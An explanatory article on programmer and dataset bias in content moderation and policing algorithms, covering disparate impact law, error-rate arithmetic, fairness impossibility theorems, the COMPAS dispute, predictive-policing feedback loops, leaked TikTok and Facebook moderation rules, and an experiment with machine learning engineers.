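# Programmer and dataset bias in policing algorithms, and how companies can detect it before release

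## What policing algorithms decide and how bias enters them

A policing algorithm is a program that flags posts, accounts, people or places as likely to break a rule or a law. The term covers programs that social media companies use to find hate speech, harassment and scams in users' posts, as well as programs that police forces use to match a face in a photograph to a name or to forecast where crime will occur. A wrongful arrest does far more harm than a deleted post, but both kinds of program are built in similar ways. People define an offence, collect past examples, fit a model to them, and choose how high a score must be before anyone acts.

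Bias here means that the program serves some group of people worse than others without a justification in the rule or law it enforces. Programmer bias comes from the rules, instructions and code that people decide on and write, while dataset bias comes from the examples the model learns from. The two overlap in practice because people also choose and label the data.

Online platforms review a large amount of content, and software already does much of that review. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said AI did 50% of its content review and expected that share to grow by the end of the year.

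### One post, from policy to appeal

A moderation system consists of the rules, software and human reviewers that determine what stays on an online platform. If a gay man posts "Happy Pride from one queer dad to all the others," he is using "queer" as a reclaimed slur, one that members of the group it targets use to express pride or belonging. Whether his post stays up depends on choices other people made before he wrote it.

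The platform's staff start by writing a policy. For example, it might ban slurs but exempt people who use one about themselves. If the writers left out that exemption, gay users would lose harmless posts even if every later step worked perfectly. The writers also decide which words count as slurs and in which languages, so a list that is thorough for English but thin for Amharic would give Amharic speakers less protection from abuse.

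Next, annotators, who may be people or models, label past posts as permitted or forbidden. The company chooses the annotators, decides how much context they see, and settles their disagreements, which are common. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes research in which human annotators agreed only moderately about statements whose hostility was implied. It also cites work that linked annotators' psychological traits to how many messages they labelled harmful. If only one annotator in five knows how gay men use the word "queer", a majority vote can discard that annotator's judgment. Companies can also reuse past moderation decisions as labels. Meta trained its own moderation model on human moderators' decisions, according to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026),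 and such a model can learn the moderators' habitual mistakes as well as their skill.

From the examples, engineers train a classifier, a model that gives an item a score or label, such as the probability that a post is hate speech. They choose whether it receives the text alone or also the thread and the author's profile. With the text alone, nothing shows that our author is a gay man talking about himself. Kath and colleagues report that toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless statements that mention minority groups and to miss implied hatred. The names of these groups probably raise the score by themselves because they appear often in abusive training posts. In newer systems, engineers instead give the written policy to a language model, so they make some of their choices when they word the instruction.

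The system acts on posts that score above a threshold, which a product team sets. A post that scores 0.83 would come down at a threshold of 0.80 but stay up at 0.90, along with some real abuse. If harmless posts by gay users tend to score higher than harmless posts by others, using the same threshold for everyone will remove more of the gay users' harmless posts.

The team also picks the action: deletion, a warning, reduced reach, or a strike against the account. Strikes compound errors, so they can widen a disparity between groups. For example, a system might wrongly remove 1% of one group's permitted posts and 4% of another's, and close an account after three removals. If the errors are independent and nobody appeals, a user who writes 100 permitted posts has about an 8% chance of losing the account in the first group and about a 77% chance in the second, nearly ten times as high.

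Managers decide which posts go to human reviewers, how many seconds reviewers spend on each, whether they can read the language it is written in, and what they see on screen. Language models can now summarise long threads for reviewers, and a summary that dropped the words "from one queer dad" would show the reviewer a slur without its context.

Last, the author may appeal. At Meta, human reviewers have usually handled appeals, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. Appeals correct only the errors that somebody contests. A company that estimates its mistakes from successful appeals will therefore underestimate those affecting groups whose members seldom appeal, perhaps because the form is not in their language or because they have given up.

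Police software uses similar steps. In facial recognition, an officer submits a photograph of an unknown person, and the program compares it with a database of known faces and returns the candidates with the highest similarity scores. People decide whose faces go into the database, where to set the score threshold, and how much other evidence an officer needs before making an arrest. Crime forecasting software uses records of past incidents to rank places by expected crime, and commanders send patrols accordingly. Its labels are recorded crimes, and what gets recorded depends partly on where officers were already looking.

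### Explicit bias, implicit bias and disparate impact

Explicit bias is unequal treatment of a group that is written into a rule, an instruction or code, such as an instruction to treat every post by people of a particular nationality as suspect. Implicit bias is unequal treatment that arises from habits of judgment, design choices or data, without anyone having written it down. Psychologists use the phrase more narrowly, for a person's unconscious attitudes. The classifier that scores "queer dad" as hateful has an implicit bias. An inspector could read every line of its code and find no mention of gay men, so finding this sort of bias requires measuring what the system does.

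American discrimination law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means that a rule that appears neutral burdens one group much more than another. Explicit and implicit bias are sources of unequal treatment, while disparate impact is a result, so a finding of disparate impact does not depend on anybody's state of mind.

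The idea comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a power plant in North Carolina that had for years employed Black workers only in its labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other operating departments. On 2 July 1965, the day the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act took effect, the company began requiring new hires in those better-paid departments to have satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests, in addition to the high school diploma it already required. Neither test was meant to measure the ability to learn a particular job. The requirements disqualified Black applicants at a substantially higher rate than white ones, while white employees hired before the diploma rule kept working and winning promotions.

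A federal appeals court had upheld the requirements because it found no discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Act also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Under the ruling, an employer that uses a practice that excludes Black workers must be able to show that it relates to job performance, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

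Seven years later, four federal agencies set a numerical test for adverse impact in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under their four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. An employer can defend a procedure by validating it, but if two procedures work about equally well, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

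The guidelines' standing is now in doubt. A Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026 found them unlawful, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to them from its regulations. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), in the *Daily Report*, points out that disparate impact liability will remain even if the guidelines are withdrawn.

Computer scientists, for their part, took the fraction and left most of the hedges behind. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace how researchers turned it into a "disparate impact metric" and built it into popular fairness toolkits:

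Pr(favourable outcome | minority group) ÷ Pr(favourable outcome | majority group) ≤ 0.8

Critics object that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Judges put more weight on tests of statistical significance, the parties argue over which populations to compare, and the employer may plead business necessity. The metric also compares every group with the majority, whereas the original four-fifths rule compared them with whichever group did best. Its result changes if one counts unfavourable outcomes instead of favourable ones, which matters when it is applied to removed posts.

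### Error rates, base rates and the swap test

The false positive rate is the share of innocent items or people that the system flags. The false negative rate is the share of violations that it misses. In content moderation, false positives lead to over-moderation, which removes speech that the rules allow, and false negatives lead to under-moderation, which leaves up speech that the rules forbid. One group can suffer both at once. A classifier that flags the word "Muslim" but misses insinuation will take down Muslims' posts about their own lives while leaving up much of the abuse aimed at them.

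The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that a system flags. People often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong, which can be very different. If 100 of 10,000 posts break the rules, a system with a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 80 of them and also flags 99 of the 9,900 permitted posts. So 99 of its 179 flags, or 55%, are wrong. If 1,000 of the 10,000 posts break the rules and the error rates stay the same, the system flags 800 violations and 90 permitted posts, so only about 10% of its flags are wrong.

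The two cases differ in their base rate, the share of a group's items that really are violations. If 2% of one group's posts break the rules and 6% of another's do, a flawless system would remove three times as large a share of the second group's posts. Removal rates alone therefore cannot establish bias. An investigator also has to know which of the removed posts the rules permitted, which depends on annotators and so brings in the difficulties of labelling.

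A swap test avoids part of this problem. The tester changes only the group that an input names or implies, such as changing "I'm a proud Christian dad" to "I'm a proud Muslim dad", and checks whether the decision changes. The tester doesn't need to know the base rate and can run the test as a black-box audit, which examines a system's inputs and outputs without looking inside it. The method works best where the two versions deserve the same answer. The words "queer" and "straight" have different histories, so a different score for "queer dad" and "straight dad" may reflect a distinction in the policy, and someone then has to judge whether that distinction is fair. A swap test also doesn't estimate how many real users a fault affects.

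### An average that hides a disparity

Suppose a platform's users write 100,000 permitted posts in a week, 95,000 by group A and 5,000 by group B. The moderation system wrongly removes 1% of A's posts and 4% of B's. An update then lowers A's rate to 0.8% and raises B's to 5%.

| | Permitted posts | Wrong removals before | Wrong removals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95,000 | 950 (1%) | 760 (0.8%) |
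| Group B | 5,000 | 200 (4%) | 250 (5%) |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 1,150 (1.15%) | 1,010 (1.01%) |

Wrong removals fall by 140, or about 12%, so the company can truthfully say the system is more accurate. But wrongful removals of group B's posts rise by a quarter, and the group's wrongful removal rate goes from four times group A's to more than six times.

This happens because the overall rate equals 0.95 times A's rate plus 0.05 times B's, so a fall of about 0.05 percentage points for A cancels a rise of a full point for B. With A's rate at 0.8%, B's could rise to 7.8%, nearly double its starting rate, before total wrong removals returned to 1,150. A system that wrongly removed 1.01% of both groups' posts would produce the same total as the one in the table, so detecting disparate impact requires a separate rate for each group.

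The four-fifths rule also fails here when applied the usual way, to the favourable outcome. After the update the system keeps 99.2% of A's permitted posts and 95% of B's, a ratio of 0.96, which is well above 0.8. B would have to lose more than a fifth of its permitted posts before the ratio dropped below that threshold. If one counts removals instead, B's rate is 6.25 times A's. Watkins and colleagues warned about this reversal, which will be severe wherever the harmful outcome is rare, as wrongful removal usually is.

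Routine quality checks could easily miss the change too. A random sample of 1,000 permitted posts would contain about 50 from group B. On average, two of those would be wrongly removed before the update and 2.5 after it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Someone might still defend the update, since it spares 190 more of A's posts and 50 fewer of B's. A company can debate this only after it has calculated the rates by group.

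There is a similar dispute at Meta. In November 2026 the company stated that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans "on average" when they enforce against violating content, while finding 10% more real violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that Meta employees had told the *Guardian* that the systems handle nuance badly, particularly in languages other than English, and often take down posts they should leave up. The employees' impressions are not a measurement and could be wrong, but they are compatible with the 13% figure if the gains were mostly on English posts. Error rates for each language would do much to settle the dispute.

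## What the mathematics shows about biased labels, error rates and feedback

A company usually calculates error rates for each language or group by comparing the system's decisions with annotators' labels. If the annotators treated one group more harshly, this comparison can show no errors even though the system removes posts from that group that the rules allow.

### How biased labels hide themselves

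Suppose groups A and B each write 1,000 posts, of which 900 are permitted and 100 break the rules. Annotators recognise every violation but also mark 5% of A's permitted posts and 20% of B's as violations. That adds 45 wrong labels for A and 180 for B. Engineers then train a classifier that reproduces the annotators' labels perfectly on both old and new posts.

If the engineers test the classifier against labels from the same annotators, its measured false positive and false negative rates are zero for both groups. But its actual false positive rates are 5% and 20%, the same as the annotators'. The test measures Pr(flag | labelled permitted), whereas the company wants to know Pr(flag | really permitted). When the flag always matches the label, the first quantity is zero however inaccurate the labels are.

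A classifier that got every post right would score worse on the same test. It would flag 100 posts in each group, but the labels show 145 violations for A and 280 for B. The other 45 and 180 posts would be counted as misses, giving false negative rates of 31% and 64%. A company choosing between the two classifiers on these results would pick the biased one, and might conclude that the accurate one was too lenient towards group B.

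All this assumes that the annotators' errors follow a pattern the classifier can learn. If annotators mark every post with the word "queer" as abuse, the classifier can learn to do so too. If they mislabel a random fifth of group B's permitted posts, most labels on any given kind of post are still right, and a classifier that follows the majority will usually decide correctly. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) models random errors in one group, with true positives turning into negatives. Once more than half of that group's true positives are mislabeled, the best classifier for the biased data rejects all of them. Training can therefore shrink or enlarge a bias. If annotators mislabel 40% of some kind of post at random, the classifier may get every such post right, but at 60% it may get every one wrong.

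For *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers changed a growing share of one group's positive training labels to negative in several datasets. In every dataset, the models then detected a smaller share of that group's real positives, while the share they detected for the other group often stayed stable. Even when the researchers changed only a small share of the labels, leaving the mislabelled group out of the training data altogether could produce models that served it better.

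Popular fairness measures treat the test labels as correct. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that researchers often admit the labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. Measuring it requires evidence from outside the labels. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues that used data from an audit study, a kind of experiment in which researchers typically send employers matched applications from different groups. Resampling the hiring data to equalise base rates seemed to produce parity on the usual measures, but the audit data still showed an absolute disparity of about 10%. For moderation, a swap test or new labels from people who know how a group uses language could provide this outside evidence.

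Statistical repairs need assumptions that can't be checked using the labels. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) shows how to reweight training examples so that training on the biased labels matches training on the true ones. The method assumes that whoever assigned the labels was trying to be accurate apart from the bias. Equalizing error rates measured on incorrect labels can also do harm. In an example from *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020), group A's labels are all correct, but 70% of group B's true negatives are labeled positive. To make the two groups' measured detection rates match, a classifier that had been 100% accurate for group A must detect only 50% of group A's positives.

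Selection rates can be compared between groups without using the labels. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) shows that a requirement to select both groups at equal rates still holds under the kinds of mislabelling it studies, while a requirement of equal detection rates can fail. But equal selection rates are a poor standard for moderation if one group actually breaks the rules more often.

### Why fairness measures conflict

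Even with perfect labels, a system usually can't satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once. One measure compares groups by positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are right. If 80% of the flags on one group's posts are right but only 50% of those on another's are, reviewers have reason to trust the flags differently. It seems fair to want groups to have equal PPVs, and also equal false positive and false negative rates.

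Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that links these quantities. Take a group with N posts and a base rate of p. It has pN violations, and the system catches a share (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. The number of correct flags is therefore pN(1 − FNR). The group also has (1 − p)N permitted posts, so the number of wrong flags is (1 − p)N × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Setting the wrong flags equal to the correct flags times that ratio, and dividing by (1 − p)N, gives:

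FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates (p), their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for a positive predictive value of 80% and a false negative rate of 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Violations (base rate) | 1,000 (10%) | 2,000 (20%) |
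| Violations caught | 700 | 1,400 |
| Permitted posts wrongly flagged | 175 | 350 |
| All permitted posts | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| False positive rate | 1.9% | 4.4% |

Group B has twice as many violations, so the system correctly flags twice as many of its posts and, at the same PPV, wrongly flags twice as many. Group B also has fewer permitted posts, so each of them is more than twice as likely to be removed as a permitted post from the other group.

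The company could bring B's false positive rate down to 1.9%, but then the two groups could no longer have both the same PPV and the same false negative rate. If it kept the PPV at 80%, the system would have to miss 69% of B's violations instead of 30%, leaving up almost 1,400 of them rather than 600. If it kept the false negative rate at 30%, B's PPV would have to rise to 90%, so a flag would be more likely to be correct for B than for the other group. Better software might achieve that, but with the same software the company may only be able to reduce wrong flags by missing more violations.

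Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about three conditions on scores, which applies before anyone sets a threshold. The first condition is calibration, which means that within each group, the score matches the share of posts that are violations, so 30% of posts with a score of 0.3 are violations. The second is that permitted posts have the same average score in both groups. The third is that violations have the same average score in both groups.

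The proof takes only a few lines. Let x be the average score of permitted posts and y the average score of violations. Calibration implies that a group's scores add up to its number of violations, pN. Dividing by N gives:

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

For instance, if violations score 0.7 on average, permitted posts must average 0.033 in a group with a base rate of 10% and 0.075 in a group with a base rate of 20%. The last two conditions require both averages to be the same across groups, which is possible only if the base rates are equal or the system is perfect, giving every violation a score of 1 and every permitted post a score of 0. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that a system can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the system is nearly perfect. The result applies to any method of scoring, including human judgment.

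### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers responded to an argument about COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. Its counts give these figures:

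| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a higher-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high score meant about the same thing for both groups. Both sides were right about the numbers. Chouldechova's equation shows that COMPAS could not have had both equal PPVs and equal error rates across the two groups in this population.

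The base rates don't explain the whole gap. With white defendants' PPV and false negative rate, a base rate of 51% would produce a false positive rate of about 38%, compared with the actual 45% for Black defendants. Most of the remaining difference reflects Black defendants' lower false negative rate, which came with more false alarms. Among defendants who weren't rearrested, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

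*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset had inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects the positive predictive values (PPVs) but makes little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

The headline of a later ProPublica article, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, overstates the theorems. If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a score must fail at least one of the measures, but it can still have equal error rates if its users accept unequal PPVs. Chouldechova thought this might be the best choice in some cases.

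### Doubtful base rates and ways around the conflict

The argument that unequal base rates justify unequal error rates holds only if the base rates were measured correctly. In the labelling example, groups A and B broke the rules equally often, but the labels gave them base rates of 14.5% and 28%. A company could use those figures to excuse a disparity that its own annotators created.

COMPAS has a similar problem because ProPublica and Northpointe measured arrests, while the courts care about crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If 60% of both Black and white defendants reoffended, and police arrested 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones, the recorded rates would be 51% and 39%, just as in Broward County. This example is hypothetical, but the arrest records alone can't rule it out.

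There is a serious argument that unequal false positive rates needn't indicate discrimination if the base rates are accurate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that these rates often reflect how risk is distributed in each group more than the quality of decisions. Suppose every post scores either 0.1 or 0.6, the scores are calibrated, and the system removes posts above 0.5. If 10% of group A's posts and 20% of group B's score 0.6, the false positive rates are 4.7% and 10%. The rates differ because group B has more borderline posts, even though the system treats posts with the same risk alike. This is a good defence of a system whose scores are accurate for both groups, but biased labels can make inaccurate scores look calibrated.

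Another reply is that exact equality is unnecessary. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of PPV and error rates that were possible for two groups on a grid of values. The count rose from 3,640 under exact equality to 199,314 when the groups could differ by up to 10 percentage points on each measure. They found more possible combinations when the base rates were 40% and 50% than when they were 10% and 20%. In their tests on real datasets, some tasks with low base rates had no solution, including one where the rates were 4% and 11%.

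This is less reassuring for moderation, where violations are often rare. A tolerance in percentage points also allows large relative differences when false positive rates are low. The rates of 1.9% and 4.4% in the earlier example would pass a five-point tolerance, even though group B's permitted posts are removed more than twice as often.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop the assumption that base rates are fixed, because people may break fewer rules if the penalties are larger. In their scheme, an institution first equalises the error rates, partly by randomising some decisions. It then adjusts each group's penalties until both groups comply equally often, which makes the base rates equal and removes the conflict. But members of different groups may receive different penalties for the same decision. On a social media platform, this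 could mean suspending one group's members for longer than another's, which would be explicit bias.

Adding more measures won't settle the matter either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if two groups' data differ, a system can pass every test on a finite checklist and still fail another, even when base rates are equal. The proof counts any difference between the groups' data as a possible failure, including harmless ones such as one group writing more about football. The theorem is a reason to distrust certificates of fairness, but it doesn't show that every system treats someone unjustly.

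### Patrols that produce their own evidence

So far the data has stayed fixed during testing, but a crime forecasting system's output affects which data it gets next, because officers record crimes where it sends them. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied this with a simple model of one officer and two districts.

In the model, an urn contains a red ball for each crime on record in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that colour. In the simplest version, crime is equally common in both districts and only the officer's discoveries enter the records.

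Suppose past patrols have left 60 records for A and 40 for B. The officer will visit A 1.5 times as often as B and so will discover 1.5 times as many crimes there, which tends to preserve the 60:40 ratio. In the long run, A's share of patrols settles at a random value drawn from a Beta(60, 40) distribution, which has an average of 60% and a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Further data will not reveal that the districts are the same, however much is collected. If each district starts with only one record, every final share is equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that one district will end up with more than 80% of the patrols.

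When crime rates are equal, feedback therefore keeps the system from correcting the disparity, though it doesn't increase it on average. When the rates differ, feedback increases the disparity without limit. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B eventually gets all the patrols, with probability 1. That could take a very long time. By a rough calculation, if each district starts with 100 records, B will have twice as many as A only after their combined total reaches about 300,000.

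The process can also go much faster. Ensign and her co-authors simulated it with police records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California, with larger differences in crime and a rule that made old records expire. Within 1,000 days, the model was sending all patrols to the district with the most past incidents. That district's fair share would have been 56.7% or 61.0%, depending on which other district they compared it with.

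Crimes that residents report greatly reduce runaway feedback, since people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reported crimes and those discovered by officers carry equal weight, the busier of the two highest-crime districts in the model receives about 60% of patrols in the long run, close to the correct 56.7%. Runaway feedback is therefore a greater danger for drug offences, which officers mostly find by looking, than for burglaries, which victims often report. This assumes that residents of both districts are equally willing to call the police.

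The paper's correction is to discard a larger share of the discoveries from places where officers go more often. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and finds a crime on 10% of days in each. The records will show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the system drops 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, it keeps nine from each and correctly estimates that the crime rates are equal. Survey statisticians get the same result without discarding data. They weight each record in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so A's 90 records divided by 0.9 and B's 10 records divided by 0.1 both come to 100.

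Ensign and her colleagues also tried their filter on PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, changing only the records they fed into it. In simulations of a year of policing without the filter, PredPol's forecasts varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the right rates. With the filter, the forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct values.

The filter adjusts for where officers go, but not for what they choose to record there. If they ignore drug use in one district and arrest people for it in the other, the corrected system will still learn a false difference in crime between the two. It also can't estimate crime in a district that officers never visit.

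### Posts that nobody reviews

Moderation systems have a similar gap in their data, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Human reviewers on social networks generally see posts that software has flagged or users have reported, and engineers use the reviewers' decisions to train the next classifier, as *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes. If neither the software nor a user flags a post, nobody labels it.

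Suppose users write 10,000 posts in each of two languages, and the system flags 875 posts in each. Reviewers uphold 700 of the flags in each language, so the PPV is 80% for both. If there were 1,000 violations in the first language and 2,800 in the second, the system missed 30% of the violations in the first and 75% in the second. A platform that reviews only flagged posts could therefore miss most of the abuse in one language without seeing any sign of it in its review data.

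This process corrects wrongly flagged posts more easily than missed violations. A reviewer who sees a wrongly flagged post can mark it as permitted, and the next classifier can learn from that, provided the reviewer doesn't share the bias. Reviewers don't see the violations the classifier misses, so they can't correct them. If engineers treat unflagged posts as permitted examples, they will train the next classifier to keep missing the same kinds of abuse. User reports help, as residents' calls do in the policing model, but only for groups whose members report abuse.

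Data from the social network Bluesky shows that such misses can be common. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two co-authors independently labelled several sets of posts, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated to be unsafe, so the system would have seemed to work fairly well to someone who checked only those. But they also judged 34.6% of a set of "near-moderated" posts, which Bluesky's moderation service had not labelled, to be unsafe. In a random sample of posts, they judged 2.7% to be unsafe.

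The weighting method from the policing model works here too, as long as every post has some chance of review. A company could review one in 10 of the posts that score just below the threshold and one in 1,000 of the other unflagged posts, then count each violation it finds as 10 or 1,000, respectively, to estimate how many it missed. As with wrongful removals, it would need a large sample to get a reliable figure for a small group.

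## Bias from the people and AI models that write the rules and code

Explicit bias, unlike bias in labels, is written down, for example in a moderator's handbook or a line of code. Much of the public evidence for it comes from leaks.

### Leaked rules

In December 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik published details of the moderation rules at TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance. According to *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*, moderators had to mark videos of disabled people as "Risk 4", which made the videos visible only in the country where the user had uploaded them. For a German user, that cut the potential audience from about a billion people to 5.5 million. If a video by a user it considered especially vulnerable passed a certain number of views, TikTok also stopped recommending it in the "For You" feed that people see when they open the app.

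The rules listed facial disfigurement, autism and Down syndrome as examples. Moderators had about half a minute to decide whether someone in a short video had one of these conditions, so they must often have guessed. They also kept a list of 24 "special users", which included people who were simply fat and a striking number with a rainbow flag in their profile.

The stated purpose was to protect these users from bullying. A TikTok spokeswoman said the company adopted the approach early on, never meant it to last, and had since replaced it. Netzpolitik's documents show that it was in force until at least September 2019. A source at the company said staff had repeatedly objected and decision-makers in China had dismissed their complaints.

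Three months later, The Intercept's *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor* described a second document, in which TikTok told moderators to keep videos out of the "For You" feed if the user had an "abnormal body shape", "too many wrinkles" or "ugly facial looks", or if the setting looked poor, for which a crack in the wall could be enough. The rationale this time was that such videos would put off new users. TikTok again said the rules were an early attempt to prevent bullying and were no longer in use. But the document never mentions bullying, and The Intercept's sources said that TikTok had applied the rules until at least late 2019.

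The documents are strong evidence of what TikTok told its moderators, and the company did not deny that such rules had existed. They are much weaker evidence of how much harm the rules caused, because neither report gives a count of the suppressed videos and The Intercept could not establish how widespread the practice was.

Facebook's rules are harder to judge because, as written, they treated all races equally. In June 2017 ProPublica published training material for the company's moderators. On one slide, moderators were asked whether the rules protected female drivers, Black children or white men from hate speech, and the correct answer was white men.

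Facebook's rules protected people from attacks based on race, sex, gender identity, religion, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. A group defined by two protected traits, such as white men, was also protected. But adding an unprotected trait, such as age or occupation, removed most of that protection, so users could attack Black children or female drivers much more freely. A person familiar with the decision said that groups like "female drivers" had not seemed especially sensitive, and that the default was to allow speech.

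This rule would pass a swap test for race, because it gave Black children the same protection as white children and Black men the same protection as white men. Its effects could still be unequal. Facebook left up a US congressman's call to kill "radicalized" Muslims, because the word "radicalized" made them an unprotected subset. When a Black Lives Matter activist wrote that all white people are racist, Facebook removed the post and disabled her account for seven days.

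Two posts that reporters picked can't establish a pattern, but Facebook later saw one in its own systems. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020), in *Facebook is overhauling its hate speech algorithms*, reported that the company was reversing years of "race-blind" practices. Although neutral, those practices had a disparate impact, because they made the company more vigilant about slurs against white users while it deleted harmless posts by people of colour. The leaked material also contained a rule that singled out migrants for only partial protection, so users could call them "filthy" but not "filth".

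Facebook's head of policy, Monika Bickert, told ProPublica that the company aimed to apply consistent standards worldwide and that the results would not always be perfect. The company then added age to its list of protected traits. Facebook still allowed attacks on poor children, according to ProPublica's follow-up later that year, *Facebook’s Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules Allows Vile Posts to Stay*.

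For the follow-up, reporters asked Facebook about 49 decisions that readers had complained about. The company admitted that its reviewers had made mistakes on 22, defended 19, and said that reviewers had never ruled on six. It lacked the information to answer on the other two. Readers chose the posts, so these figures don't give an error rate for Facebook as a whole, but they show that moderators often departed from the written rules. A leaked rulebook is therefore an unreliable guide to what users experienced.

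Facebook's researchers recommended retuning the software to concentrate on hate speech against Black, Jewish, LGBTQ, Muslim and mixed-race people, because a survey had found those posts to be the worst. According to Axios' *Facebook sidelined hate speech study* (2021), the company's leaders rejected the plan. A spokesman said that Facebook had adopted parts of it, and that adopting all of it would have meant fewer automated removals of hate speech. The researchers thought fairness meant giving the most protection to the groups that suffer the worst attacks, while the leaders thought it meant treating everyone the same.

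Some police software has had an ethnic category built into it. In December 2020 IPVM, a publication that covers the surveillance industry, reported on a 2018 test document from the Chinese technology company Huawei. According to the document, face recognition software from another Chinese company, Megvii, had passed a test of a "Uyghur alert", a function for picking out members of a mostly Muslim minority from western China. Huawei replied that this was only a test and had not been used in the real world. Megvii said that it did not design its systems to target or label ethnic groups. The document does not prove that any police force used the function. But a low error rate would not have made the function acceptable, because a more accurate alert would have made it easier to single out Uyghurs.

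### An experiment with 400 engineers

Most bias in policing algorithms probably doesn't come from rules like these. Two common explanations are the data and the programmers, who are mostly men and seldom Black or Latino. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, compared the two explanations in a field experiment with about 400 machine learning engineers.

Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the biographical details on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. This produced 8.2 million predictions. The people had all taken a standardised test, so the researchers knew their real scores. They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

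- The first group received biased training data. In the study's public registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call it a "dataset of convenience", a sample of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at mathematics.
- The second group received representative data.
- The third group received the biased data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth group received the biased data, the reminder, and a short paper that explained how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

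Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards for accuracy. For example, they set students one of two pass marks and offered them one of two amounts of extra credit. To measure bias, they compared the predictions with the real scores and ran a swap test on the applicant's gender.

Most of the bias came from the training data. Engineers with representative data wrote less biased programs. About a third of this benefit came from the engineers working longer and responding more strongly to the rewards, presumably because extra work achieved more with good data. A company that tests a better dataset by feeding it to an existing program would miss this part of the benefit.

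The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who received the technical paper and understood its advice reduced bias, but most didn't follow the advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

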